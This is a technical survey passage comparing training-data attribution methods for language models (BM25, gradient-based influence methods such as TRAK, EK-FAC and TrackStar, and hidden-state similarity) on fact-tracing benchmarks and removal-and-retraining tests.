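Hidden states reflect everything the model uses to predict the next token, including a text's format, tone and type of task. Two documents can therefore be close because both are numbered lists. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared the nearest neighbors that several methods found in fine-tuning data. In mathematics and code, neighbors often had the same step-by-step structure. Refusals of unsafe requests appeared next to statements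 about the model's knowledge cutoff, although the topics are unrelated. This pattern appeared with hidden states, gradients and an encoder.

This can be an advantage when a model refuses a harmless request, since the cause may well be a refusal on another subject. But if the model gives a wrong date for the Space Needle, retrieving short factual sentences about other towers doesn't help explain the error.

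Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. On this test, a score of 0.5 is chance. Between different families of methods, only word overlap paired with encoders scored above 0.65, so an encoder search is more like a flexible BM25 than a substitute for gradients that takes less compute.

The share of an output's neighbors that comes from each source also depends partly on how the documents were sampled. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* draws about 1,600 documents from each of eight groups of Olmo training text, regardless of how much of each group the model trained on. If 40 percent of an output's neighbors were reasoning traces, that figure would partly reflect the equal sampling. The paper warns that these shares are not causal contributions.

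### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree mainly because they count different documents as correct. Similarity does best when the goal is to find an example of the same class, as in the tests by Li, Zhao and colleagues. Sun and colleagues tested the encoder GTE-Small both on this kind of task and on predicting the effect of training. On Tulu, its top result came from the same source dataset as the test example 77 percent of the time, but its prediction score was only 1.1 out of 100.

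Pezeshkpour and colleagues' results seem to contradict this, since similarity did well there even though they retrained the models. But their classifiers had only two or three labels. Removing hundreds of similar examples, most of which probably have the same label, is likely to make a classifier less likely to predict that label. Predicting how random subsets will affect a model trained on dozens of tasks is much harder.

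Results also depend on the other documents in the corpus. The harmless examples in the test by Li, Zhao and colleagues were ordinary requests, such as how to recycle paper, which are easy to tell from instructions for identity theft. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) added harmful requests with safe answers to a similar test, and the attribution methods' scores dropped substantially. Facts are even harder to trace, because many documents have the same format and differ only in a name or a date. When Yu and colleagues traced fictitious facts, RepSim did poorly in every setting.

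Hidden states are therefore a reasonable first choice for finding which kind of fine-tuning data caused a behavior. Adding an encoder to BM25 helps find paraphrases of a fact. In both cases, someone still has to read the results.

Another useful check is to add to the index documents that the model never trained on, such as new paraphrases of the output. These may well rank at the top, since embeddings can be computed for any text. If they rank as high as the real training documents, similarity to the output is not evidence that the model learned it from the documents ranked highest.

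## Why BM25 rivals gradient methods on fact-tracing benchmarks

BM25 doesn't use the model, yet it often beats gradient methods at finding the training text behind a factual statement. Akyürek and colleagues reported this in 2022. Some later studies got the same result and others got the opposite. There are four main explanations. The training text may state the facts in the same words as the query. The model may have known the facts already, which leaves little gradient to measure. The benchmark may count the wrong documents as correct. In a long document, the few words that matter may be outweighed by the rest.

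### Facts with known sources

Nobody knows which documents an ordinary model learned a given fact from, so Akyürek and colleagues fine-tuned a model on facts they chose. The model was mT5-base, which has 580 million parameters and fills in blanks. Its training sentences came from TREx, a collection of Wikipedia abstracts with labels for the facts in each sentence. Each training example has a name missing, and the model learns to supply it. The queries come from another dataset, LAMA, which puts the same facts into short templates such as "Kenneth Leighton plays ___", where the answer is "piano". A training sentence counts as correct if its labels include the fact in the query. This benchmark, FTRACE-TREx, has 1.56 million training examples and 31,479 queries.

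mT5 had already read Wikipedia in pretraining. The researchers therefore kept only the facts it seemed to learn from fine-tuning. For these, the right answer wasn't among its top three guesses before fine-tuning and was its first guess afterward.

The experiment compared BM25, with default settings, to two methods that use the model. One was TracIn, a gradient method that leaves out the Hessian. It compares the gradients of the query and the training example at several checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and adds up the results. The other compared hidden states. Both used cosine similarity. For each method, the table shows the better of the results from the pretrained and fine-tuned models.

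| Method | MRR | Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.776 | 60.9% |
| TracIn | 0.624 | 57.5% |
| Hidden states | 0.643 | 57.9% |
| TracIn and hidden states combined | 0.677 | 61.7% |
| Any example with the same answer | 0.145 | 10.3% |

BM25 has a clear lead in MRR. According to the paper's text, it also outperforms the neural methods in recall@10, but the paper's table has the combination slightly ahead. That gap is less than one percentage point, and BM25's score varied by more than two points between samples of queries, so the two methods are effectively tied in recall@10.

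The test also favors the neural methods, because every method ranked only a few hundred candidates per query, including all the correct examples and BM25's top 100. This hardly affects BM25's score. If BM25 ranks three wrong examples above the first correct one in the full corpus, all three are in its top 100 and therefore in the candidate set, so the correct example stays at rank 4. (If the first correct example is below rank 100, it adds less than 0.01 to the average either way.)

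TracIn has no such guarantee. If it ranks a correct example fourth among the candidates, a thousand wrong examples outside the candidate set might still have higher TracIn scores. BM25's figures are therefore exact, but the other methods' figures are upper limits. A neural method that beats BM25 on the candidate set might not do so on the full corpus.

### Invented entities with several names

Akyürek and colleagues suspected that real facts put gradient methods at a disadvantage, so they built a second benchmark, FTRACE-Synth, from invented facts the model couldn't have seen in pretraining. It has 5,000 entities, each identified by a number and written four ways, such as "4-entity" and "entity-IV", and 37 relations, each phrased two ways, such as "was born in" and "birth place is".

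The ranking reversed, with TracIn reaching an MRR of 1.00, hidden states 0.996, and BM25 0.877. Of TracIn's top ten results, 99.5 percent were correct, compared with 52 percent of BM25's. BM25 treats "4-entity" and "entity-IV" as different words. TracIn's recall@10 was only 8 percent because each query has far more than ten correct examples.

The scores for the neural methods are again upper limits, so TracIn might not score perfectly on the full corpus. The larger problem is that the new benchmark both used facts that were new to the model and varied the names, so the experiment can't show which change made the difference.

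### Shared names and generous labels

FTRACE-TREx rewards matching names more than its description suggests. For the query about Kenneth Leighton, BM25's top results come from a sentence saying that the composer wrote a fantasia for piano. The benchmark counts this as correct, though the sentence doesn't say that he played the piano. For "Mishal Husain works for ___" (answer "BBC"), one example counted as correct is a sentence about her taking over the job of reading out the words on a BBC spelling show. Both sentences contain the subject and the answer but only hint at the fact.

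TREx's labels were produced semi-automatically, and Akyürek and colleagues warn that some may be wrong. Two examples are too few to tell how common such loose labels are, but where they occur, they favor a method like BM25 that looks for the subject and the answer in the same sentence.

The neural methods also seem to have relied partly on matching words, which BM25 did better on this benchmark. TracIn's top results for Leighton were about Leighton Park School, a priest named Kenneth Augustine Bray and a church on Leighton Road. Both neural methods worked best when they used only the model's first layer, which turns each token into a vector. Akyürek and colleagues conclude that much of the success of hidden states comes from lexical similarity.

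Shared wording therefore explains much of BM25's success, as the drop in its precision on Chen and colleagues' paraphrased queries also suggests. It doesn't explain why gradient methods miss documents that a model demonstrably learned from.

### Why a known fact leaves a small gradient

If a model already predicts a training example almost perfectly, training on it again hardly changes the model. The gradient is close to zero, and so is any influence score computed from it. Akyürek and colleagues call this saturation.

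Their evidence for this theory is mixed. For facts learned in fine-tuning, TracIn did better with checkpoints from early pretraining (MRR 0.62) than with checkpoints from fine-tuning (0.49). That fits the theory if the model had learned most of these facts before the first fine-tuning checkpoint, at 5,000 steps. For facts learned in pretraining, the fine-tuning checkpoints should have been nearly useless, but they did better than the pretraining ones (0.64 against 0.54).

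Yu and colleagues give the exact size of the effect for a single token. Let p be the probability the model gives to the correct token. The standard training loss, called cross-entropy, is −ln p. An alternative is the negative log-odds, −ln(p/(1−p)), which compares the probability of the correct token with the probability of all the others together. Take any parameter of the model, and let p′ be the rate at which p changes with it. The rates at which the two losses change are

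$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\left(-\ln p\right) = -\frac{p'}{p}$$

$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\left(-\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right) = -\frac{p'}{p}-\frac{p'}{1-p} = -\frac{p'}{p\,(1-p)}$$

Multiplying the second rate by (1 − p) gives the first. This holds for every parameter, so

$$\nabla L_{\text{cross-entropy}} = (1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{log-odds}}$$

The cross-entropy and log-odds gradients point in the same direction, but the cross-entropy gradient shrinks as the model becomes more confident. It is half as long as the log-odds gradient at a probability of 0.5 and a hundredth as long at 0.99.

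Cross-entropy multiplies each token's log-odds gradient by one minus the token's predicted probability, so the words that taught the model a fact count for less as the model learns it better. This changes the ranking because a document's gradient combines the gradients of all its tokens. Suppose a document contains the answer to the query, which the model predicts with a probability of 0.99, and an arbitrary number, which it predicts with a probability of 0.2. If the answer contributes 10 to the document's score with log-odds gradients and the number contributes 1, cross-entropy multiplies these contributions by 0.01 and 0.8, reducing them to 0.1 and 0.8.

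The query's gradient shrinks too, but this affects the ranking much less. If the answer is a single token, the shrinkage multiplies every document's score by the same number and leaves their order unchanged.

### A benchmark that changes one thing at a time

To separate the explanations, Yu and colleagues built the Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT), which has two tasks. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts and varied the training documents one feature at a time.

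In Function Bindings, the model learns that an invented function always returns the same value. For example, f2 returns v2 for any input, and both names are tokens new to the model. A language model wrote the training documents in seven genres, including tutorials, cheat sheets and test files. The queries have the form "The output of f2(67) is", a phrasing that doesn't occur in these documents.

In Rule Routings, the model learns how a fictional depot sorts objects into two queues. Under one rule, luggage goes to the Birch queue if it has a red strap and to the Cedar queue otherwise, and it doesn't matter whether the luggage is torn, heavy or locked. Each document lists eight worked cases and states the rule. The query describes a new kind of bag with a new combination of properties, and the model has to name its queue.

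The researchers wrote between 1 and 50 documents for each fact. For the function task, they also made a version with one distractor per document. Each distractor is a single line, such as "The output of g2(67) is v2", that copies the query's phrasing and contains the right answer but is about another function.

The next table shows recall@N for 50 facts, where N is the number of correct documents per fact. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores 0.01 or 0.02. TRAK and EK-FAC are gradient methods that approximate the inverse Hessian in different ways, and TRAK also compresses the gradients.

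| Task | Documents per fact | BM25 | EK-FAC | TRAK | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | 1 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.09 |
| Functions | 50 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Functions with distractors | 50 | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Routing rules | 50 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.29 |

BM25 is nearly perfect because the benchmark gives it unique words to match. The name f2 occurs only in documents about f2, and each routing rule has its own property words, such as "strap". Adding distractors that copy the rest of the query lowers BM25's score only to 0.89. Yu and colleagues say that future benchmarks should remove this shortcut.

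Repeating a fact in more documents hurts the gradient methods, but some of the decline may come from training on each document fewer times. All models ran for about the same number of training steps, so each document was used 200 times when there was one per fact and only four times when there were 50. Increasing the number of facts usually had a smaller effect than adding documents for each fact, though EK-FAC's recall fell from 0.67 to 0.22 when the number of functions rose from 50 to 100.

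### Confidence, length and dilution

Yu and colleagues describe the main failure as dilution. A document about a function has around 240 tokens, but only a few carry the evidence, and standard methods average over all of them. The researchers tried two remedies. One replaces cross-entropy with log-odds when computing the documents' gradients, and the other scores a document by the average of its ten highest-scoring tokens.

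Their detailed results let us tell the effects apart. This table shows average recall for Grad-Dot, which takes the dot product of the query's gradient and the document's.

| How Grad-Dot scores a document | Functions | With distractors | Routing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, average of all tokens | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Cross-entropy, top ten tokens | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Log-odds, average of all tokens | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
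| Log-odds, sum of all tokens | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.22 |
| Log-odds, top ten tokens | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.31 |

On the plain function task, changing the loss solves almost the whole problem, while picking the top tokens without changing the loss barely helps. So the main obstacle was the (1 − p) factor, which had nearly erased the answer's contribution, rather than the length of the document.

Averaging token scores favors short distractors over real documents, because it divides a distractor's total by about 12 and a real document's by about 240. Summing the token scores instead raises recall from 0.05 to 0.85. Scoring only the top ten tokens also removes the effect of length, and it discards the noise from the rest of the document.

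EK-FAC is an exception. Picking the top tokens raised its recall on the plain function task from 0.59 to 0.89 even with cross-entropy, so dilution matters for some methods.

The confidence factor also causes TRAK's collapse to zero. TRAK computes log-odds gradients, then multiplies each document's score by one minus the average probability of its tokens, to imitate cross-entropy. This factor was below 0.01 for the real documents, which the model had nearly memorized, and 0.17 to 0.20 for the distractors, which it predicted less well. The distractors therefore got about twenty times the weight or more.

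The two remedies together raised average recall by 35 to 72 percentage points across six gradient methods, but they didn't make gradient methods better than BM25 on every task. On the routing rules, the best gradient method still scored 0.55, while BM25 scored 1.00. TrackStar, the method of Chang and colleagues, stayed at 0.13 with distractors, possibly because it normalizes each document's gradient in a way that favors short texts.

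The models are also unusual in that fine-tuning on invented facts lowered their accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, from 49.5 percent to between 20 and 34 percent. Every answer in the benchmark is a single token, so the results may not hold for long answers.

### Removing the documents and training again

CATT still counts documents as correct because they state the fact. Researchers can test whether these documents are the ones that matter by removing them and retraining the model. *TRAK* (2023), which introduced the method of that name, reports such a test on FTRACE-TREx. BM25 found the labeled examples better than TRAK did, but removing TRAK's top-ranked examples lowered the model's accuracy more than removing every example the benchmark labels as correct. The paper attributes TRAK's low retrieval score to the benchmark.

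Yu and colleagues ran a stricter version with mT5-small, which has 300 million parameters. They chose 50 facts that the model had learned in fine-tuning. The benchmark labels 11,522 training examples as stating these facts. Each method selected the same number of examples for removal, and the researchers fine-tuned the model again from its pretrained state without those examples. With nothing removed, retrained models answered 86 percent of the 50 queries correctly on average. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell after each method's removals.

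| Examples selected by | 2,000 removed | 5,000 removed | 11,522 removed | Share of labeled examples in the largest removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 3 | 5 | 15 | 76% |
| The benchmark's labels | 4 | 4 | 9 | 100% |
| TRAK, as published | 9 | 10 | 8 | 13% |
| TRAK, log-odds | 13 | 28 | 40 | 24% |
| EK-FAC, cross-entropy | 13 | 25 | 30 | 17% |
| EK-FAC, log-odds and top ten | 20 | 32 | 46 | 28% |
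| Grad-Dot, cross-entropy | 3 | 7 | 7 | 8% |
| Grad-Dot, log-odds and top ten | 11 | 16 | 23 | 18% |

The second row is the most surprising, because the model still answers more than three quarters of the queries without training on any of the examples that supposedly taught it the facts. Pretraining may have nearly taught it the answers, so that fine-tuning on other facts was enough for it to produce them. The labels may also miss some sentences that state the facts. Either way, how well a method finds the labeled examples is a poor test of how well it finds the influential ones. BM25 found 76 percent of the labeled examples, but removing everything it selected lowered the model's score by only 15 points.

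EK-FAC with both remedies found far fewer labeled examples than BM25 but did three times as much damage. Some of that damage was indirect, since its selection also lowered accuracy on other facts with the same relation by 14 points, compared with 2 for BM25's. Yu and colleagues explain that some of the top-ranked examples teach a pattern of answers, such as which kind of word completes "plays ___". These examples influence the answer, but someone looking for the source of one fact would probably call them irrelevant.

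The stricter test didn't reproduce the advantage of TRAK in its published form. Removing the examples TRAK selected lowered the model's score by 8 points. Several differences could explain the discrepancy. The original version combined ten models, while Yu and colleagues used one. The original test also removed the top 500 examples for each fact, so the total number removed could differ between methods. It measured losses from 100 percent, although a model retrained with nothing removed already loses about 14 points.

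### Tests on which BM25 trails

Jiao and colleagues designed a test to take away BM25's advantage. They picked 20 pairs of answers, such as Italy and Canada, and changed the answer from the first to the second in half of the training examples where the first was correct. One altered example says that caciocavallo, a cheese, comes from Canada. After fine-tuning on these examples, a model completed "Pietro Ferrero's life ended in" with "Canada" instead of "Italy". The task was to find the training examples behind such errors.

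This differs from finding the source of a fact, because no training example says that Ferrero died in Canada. The model learned to answer "Canada" where "Italy" is correct from examples about cheese and other subjects. The only word BM25 can reliably match is the answer, "Canada", which also appears in true statements about the country.

Jiao and colleagues also ran the same methods on a small version of FTRACE-TREx, so the results show how much performance depends on the task. The table gives recall@50 in percent, and the gradient method is the cosine similarity of gradients.

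| Model | FTRACE: BM25 | FTRACE: gradients | Swapped answers: BM25 | Swapped answers: gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 78 | 23 | 31 | 49 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 86 | 13 | 24 | 58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87 | 26 | 31 | 63 |

The paper's claim that gradient methods "consistently" beat the baselines on swapped answers is too strong. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the dot product of gradients reached a recall of only 23 percent. BM25's MRR was between 0.68 and 0.83, so it usually ranked at least one altered example near the top, but it missed most of the others.

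Retraining supports the gradient ranking here. The researchers removed the top ten examples each method selected for each altered answer, then retrained the models. The models still gave the wrong answer 18 to 27 percent of the time after BM25's selections were removed. When the cosine method's selections were removed instead, the rate was 13 percent for Pythia, 10 percent for the smaller Llama and 1 percent for the larger one.

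LESS, a normalized gradient method, also did better than BM25 in the retraining test on FTRACE-TREx, despite its low recall. On the larger Llama, its recall@50 was 4 percent, compared with 87 percent for BM25. After retraining, the model answered 29 percent of the queries correctly when the removed examples came from LESS and 39 percent when they came from BM25. Jiao and colleagues report no result for retraining with nothing removed, so the size of either effect is uncertain, but the two methods can still be compared.

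BM25 also did poorly at choosing fine-tuning data for BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. A model trained on its choices scored 62.5, the lowest of any method, while random choices averaged 65.6. Reasoning problems can need the same skill without sharing any unusual words. BM25's choices gave the highest score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but beat random choices by less than one point. For choosing pretraining data, BM25 was about as good as comparing gradients, which took 11 times as much compute.

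### Matching the method to the task

BM25 is the best first choice for finding text that states a fact if the query shares a rare word, such as a name, with the right documents and few others. In CATT, it ranked 5,000 documents for 200 queries in about six seconds on a CPU. The job that computed EK-FAC and two simpler gradient scores took 39 hours on a GPU. BM25 becomes less reliable when an entity has several names, and is a poor choice for tracing a habit the model learned from examples about many subjects.

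Gradient methods suit questions about a model's habits and about which documents changed the model, but their settings matter as much as the choice between them and BM25. A comparison that uses cross-entropy gradients and averages over whole documents may show only that the model had learned its training text well. Using log-odds gradients instead is an easy improvement. Keeping only the top tokens helps most when documents differ greatly in length, but it made little difference in the retraining test on FTRACE-TREx.

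## Whether the documents that search finds influence the model

The retraining tests described so far used models fine-tuned on fairly small datasets. Most of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining, which costs too much to repeat. Chang and colleagues therefore looked for evidence of influence that doesn't require retraining. They pretrained an 8-billion-parameter model on C4 for two epochs, then ranked all 365 million passages in C4 for each of 5,415 facts.

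Each fact is a prompt with a known answer, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:" with the answer "USA". The sample ranges from rare facts, whose pairs of names occur together in fewer than ten C4 passages, to common ones, whose pairs occur together in more than 100,000. The researchers traced the correct answer for every prompt, including the 29 percent that the model got wrong.

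### How TrackStar scores a passage

The plain gradient product is the dot product of the query's gradient and the passage's. A few parameters with very large gradients can dominate it. So can long passages, because a passage's gradient adds up over its tokens. TrackStar corrects for both problems:

1. It divides each number in a gradient by the usual size of that parameter's gradient. The optimizer, the program that adjusts the parameters during training, already keeps a record of these sizes.
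2. It compresses the gradient by random projection, which replaces the original numbers with a much smaller set of random weighted sums.
3. It shrinks the directions that many gradients have in common.
4. It scales the result to length 1, so that the score is a cosine.

For a text z, which can be a query or a passage, this gives

$$G(z)=R^{-1/2}\,P\,\frac{\nabla L(z)}{\sqrt{V}},\qquad \text{score}(d,q)=\frac{G(d)\cdot G(q)}{\lVert G(d)\rVert\,\lVert G(q)\rVert}$$

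V holds the average squared gradient of each parameter, P is the random projection, and R, which is used in place of the Hessian, records how large the compressed gradients tend to be in each direction.

The main novelty is in how TrackStar computes R. Earlier methods used only the training passages, and Chang and colleagues found that the top results then often imitated the wording of the prompt. They mixed in the gradients of the queries:

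$$R=\lambda R_{\text{queries}}+(1-\lambda)R_{\text{training}}$$

On C4 they set λ to 0.99. If hundreds of queries contain "was born in the city of", their gradients share a large component for those words. Shrinking that component gives more weight to the parts of the gradient that distinguish one person from another. Someone tracing a single output usually has no such set of queries and would have to compute R from the training passages alone.

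### Stating the fact and changing the answer

Chang and colleagues measure support with MRR and recall@10, and influence with a "tail-patch" score. To compute this score, they train the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved passage and record the change in the probability of the answer. If the step raises the probability of "1962" from 0.60 to 0.61, the score is one percentage point. They average the scores over each method's top ten passages and over all the facts.

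The comparison included two tests, and the smaller one used 19.6 million of TREx's labeled Wikipedia sentences as candidates. Gecko is a text encoder from Google.

| Ranking of TREx sentences | Tail-patch score (points) | MRR | Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences labeled as stating the fact | +0.52 | – | – |
| BM25 | +0.41 | 0.592 | 77.3% |
| Gecko | +0.31 | 0.620 | 79.4% |
| Plain gradient product | +0.35 | 0.064 | 11.4% |
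| Gradient cosine | +0.65 | 0.266 | 35.8% |
| TrackStar | +0.90 | 0.365 | 49.6% |

In the larger test, the candidates were all the passages the model had trained on. The two simpler gradient methods in this table divide by the usual gradient size.

| Ranking of C4 passages | Tail-patch score (points) | MRR | Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | +0.83 | 0.687 | 84.5% |
| Gecko | +0.54 | 0.636 | 82.6% |
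| Gradient product | +0.04 | 0.003 | 1.5% |
| Gradient cosine | +1.95 | 0.252 | 39.3% |
| TrackStar | +2.11 | 0.338 | 51.5% |

BM25 is about twice as good as TrackStar at finding a C4 passage that states the fact, but a training step on one of TrackStar's top passages raises the answer's probability two and a half times as much as a step on one of BM25's. In the TREx test, even training on the sentences labeled as stating the fact raised the probability less than training on TrackStar's results.

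TrackStar's advantage over labeled sentences depends on whether the model already got the fact right. For facts it got right, labeled sentences added 0.32 points and TrackStar's results added 0.69. For facts it got wrong, the figures were 1.10 and 1.42, so a sentence that states such a fact has more than three quarters of the effect of TrackStar's results. When the model already gets a fact right, training on it again has little effect, and passages that make the answer more likely in other ways have a larger advantage.

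Averaging over ten results also puts BM25 at a disadvantage. A fact has only 2.5 labeled sentences on average, so most of BM25's top ten can't be labeled sentences. BM25's top result alone scored +0.81, close to the +0.89 for labeled sentences, but TrackStar's top result scored +1.90.

The tail-patch score is also sensitive to the wording of the prompt, though BM25's MRR is not. When prompts like "The birthplace of [name] is" replaced the original templates, BM25's tail-patch score fell from +0.41 to +0.22 and Gecko's from +0.31 to +0.01. TrackStar scored higher than both with every wording.

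The TREx test also shows that using a small set of candidates can greatly inflate a method's score. TRAK's MRR was 0.401 when the candidates included only 300 wrong sentences per fact, but 0.001 when it had to search all 19.6 million sentences.

TrackStar's MRR may understate what gradient methods can do, because TrackStar uses cross-entropy gradients, which shrink as the model becomes confident. Chang and colleagues also tried log-odds gradients and saw almost no difference. But they multiplied each token's gradient by the factor that converts log-odds back to cross-entropy, so their experiment didn't test the remedy that Yu and colleagues later proposed.

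### What TrackStar finds instead

Many of the passages that TrackStar ranks highest don't state the fact. These are some of its first results from C4:

| Prompt and answer | TrackStar's first result |
|---|---|
| Disneyland is named after: Walt Disney | A page about Gerlaw City, "named after Robert Gerlaw" |
| Alemayehu Shumye died in the city of: Addis Ababa | A biography of a professor named Alemayehu Mariam |
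| Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema had the following native language: Dutch | A genealogy page that gives his birthplace as Amsterdam |
| Cadillac was formed in the city of: Detroit | An announcement for a podcast about comics and 1990s nostalgia |

The page about Gerlaw City states the same relation between different names, and the model could learn from it that places are named after people. The professor shares only a first name with the man in the prompt, but the name is Ethiopian, and the model may have guessed the capital from it. Chang and colleagues call such guesses priors, meaning general tendencies such as answering "English" when a prompt asks for a language. The genealogy page supports its answer in two steps, since people born in Amsterdam usually speak Dutch. The podcast announcement is irrelevant.

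For facts whose two names occur together in 100 to 1,000 C4 passages, close to 40 percent of TrackStar's top ten passages state the fact, and another 40 percent or so contain at least part of one of the names. Across all facts, 62 percent of the passages contain at least part of the answer.

A high tail-patch score can mean that a passage taught the model a fact or only that it made a word more likely everywhere. A page that repeats "English" dozens of times may raise the probability of "English" for every prompt about a language, including those where the answer is French. Chang and colleagues don't report such side effects. Measuring how the same training step changes the word's probability on a few prompts where it is the wrong answer would reveal them.

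The results are even less direct for someone debugging a wrong answer. Chang and colleagues traced the answers that a model got wrong on 1,592 prompts, and found a passage stating the model's answer for only 28.5 percent of them. Many of the answers with such a passage were correct in another sense. For example, the benchmark listed Ricky Gervais's job as "comedian", and the model said "actor". Most of the other passages matched only part of a name, which suggests that the model was guessing.

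TrackStar ranks supporting passages higher as models improve. Its MRR rose during pretraining, and it also rose with model size across the three models the researchers trained (154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters). Chang and colleagues suggest that more capable models rely more on text that states the fact, but gradients from a better model may simply give a less noisy estimate of influence. Even at 8 billion parameters, TrackStar's MRR on C4 is half of BM25's.

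### What one more training step can measure

The tail-patch score has a built-in connection to gradient methods. Let g_q and g_d be the gradients of the query and the document, and let η be the learning rate, which sets the size of a training step. In the simplest form of training, the query's loss after one step on the document is approximately

$$L_q(\theta-\eta\,g_d)\approx L_q(\theta)-\eta\,g_q\cdot g_d$$

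The drop in loss is the learning rate times the plain gradient product. The test therefore gives gradient methods an advantage over BM25, because it nearly measures the quantity they compute and uses the same finished model.

However, the plain product had a far lower tail-patch score than BM25 on C4, even though it should have the best score of all according to the approximation. Chang and colleagues found that it often retrieves long, irrelevant passages, and they conclude that TrackStar's corrections mainly remove noise. Compression is probably one source of that noise. Random projection adds an error to each product in proportion to the lengths of the two gradients, so among 365 million passages, those with the longest gradients can rank highest by chance.

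A more serious limitation is that training on a document for one more step at the end is very different from removing it before training. Suppose a model learned the Space Needle's opening date from three pages and now gives "1962" a probability of 0.99. One more step on any of those pages can add at most one percentage point. If the developers had left out all three, the probability might have been 0.1. The pages would have tail-patch scores near zero even though they taught the model the date.

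The model in the TREx test was trained on C4, but the candidates were sentences from Wikipedia, whether or not C4 contained them. Their scores measure what the finished model would learn from training on these sentences, so they can't show what it learned from them during its original training.

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, used a variant of the tail-patch test and got the opposite result for BM25 and TrackStar. Their own method, DABGO, trains one copy of the model for ten steps to make the output more likely and another for ten steps to make it less likely, then ranks training passages by how much their loss differs between the copies. The reasoning is that if learning the output changes the model's loss on a passage, learning the passage would have changed the model's loss on the output.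 The influence function is symmetric in the same way, since its value stays the same when the query and the document are swapped. DABGO needs no gradients for the training passages, but it has to run both copies over the entire corpus for every output.

Berdoz and colleagues trained small models on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia and 2 million tokens of Project Gutenberg books, then traced passages the models had generated. For each tracing method, they took one training step on the top ten results together and measured the percentage change in the output's probability, counting decreases as well as increases.

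| Top ten passages from | Wikipedia | Gutenberg |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 8.8 | 50.0 |
| TrackStar | 8.9 | 56.2 |
| Gecko | 29.9 | 215.8 |
| BM25 | 57.0 | 103.0 |
| DABGO | 77.7 | 355.1 |

TrackStar did about as well as random choice on Wikipedia. Its first result for a sentence about ancient Rome was a list of rulers in the British Isles. Berdoz and colleagues left out the part of R that comes from the queries and used far smaller models than the one on which TrackStar did well.

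The outputs also favor BM25 more than short answers do. A sentence's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so if each of 20 tokens becomes 2 percent more likely, the sentence becomes 49 percent more likely. A passage that shares ordinary phrases with the output can therefore have a large effect even if it is unrelated to the claim. Another difference is that decreases count too, so a passage that makes the output less likely gets as much credit as one that makes it more likely.

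The two studies are compatible, but together they show that a tail-patch result for short facts doesn't carry over to whole sentences. Berdoz and colleagues also retrained their Gutenberg model without each method's top 20, 50 or 100 passages. Removing DABGO's selections raised the loss most, but this check covered only four outputs.

### Removing documents before training

The retraining test in *TRAK* also separates support from influence, but it does so by removing training examples. The test used 50 facts that a small mT5 model had learned when it was fine-tuned on FTRACE-TREx. *TRAK* removed three different sets of examples and fine-tuned new models on the rest.

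| Examples removed | Number | Fall in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK's top 500 for each fact | 17,914 | 34 |
| BM25's top 500 for each fact | 18,146 | 10 |
| All examples labeled as stating the facts | 10,780 | 12 |

TRAK was worse than BM25 at finding supporting examples on this benchmark (an MRR of 0.42 against 0.77), but removing the examples TRAK found did over three times as much damage. The comparison is fair because the two removals were nearly the same size. The removals may not have caused the falls of 10 and 12 points, since the models that Yu and colleagues retrained on this benchmark lost about 14 points with nothing removed.

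*TRAK* gives two possible ways a model can learn a fact without the examples that state it. The model may combine other facts. For example, if it has learned that the largest pyramid is in Giza and that Giza is in Egypt, it can name the pyramid's country. It may also learn a pattern, such as "a person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian", and apply it to Korea.

TRAK succeeded here but failed the tail-patch test, where its top results lowered the answer's probability by 0.02 points on average. The settings differ too much to tell which test is flawed. A method that works on a million short fine-tuning examples may fail on a larger corpus because of noise.

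Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, applied removal and retraining to pretraining. They trained a GPT-2 model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia and tested it on 3,221 facts, each linking two names that occur together at least ten times in the corpus. A fact counted as learned if the model preferred the right answer in all three phrasings of a question. They then removed every sentence that contained both names of a learned fact, along with sentences that contained only one of the names if that name had fewer than 30,000 mentions, and trained again.

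The original model had learned about 660 of the facts. The retrained model failed on only 261 of these, so it still got about 400 right. Some of the 400 may be right only because of the multiple-choice format. If the removals leave the model with little information about Warsaw, for example, it becomes less likely to choose "Warsaw" over "Prague" as the capital of the Czech Republic. The filter also misses sentences that refer to a name indirectly. Even so, the result resembles the fine-tuning tests, where models kept giving answers after researchers had removed the text that stated them.

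Sindlinger and colleagues then tested influence methods on the 261 facts that did depend on the removed text. For each fact, they mixed its sentences with 5 million others and counted how many of a method's top ten sentences contained both names. They ranked sentences by influence contrast, the influence on the right answer minus the influence on a wrong one, which should cancel the effect of a sentence that merely suits the question. TrackStar, the best method on facts, reached at most 26 percent precision. With K-FAC, a method that approximates the Hessian layer by layer, 19 percent of the top results contained both names and 66 percent contained only one. Some of these results were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers blame scaling gradients to length 1, which gives a single mention great weight in a very short text.

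These precision figures are probably too low. A sentence with only one name counts as a miss, but for rarer names the researchers had removed such sentences too, so some of the misses may have helped the model learn the fact.

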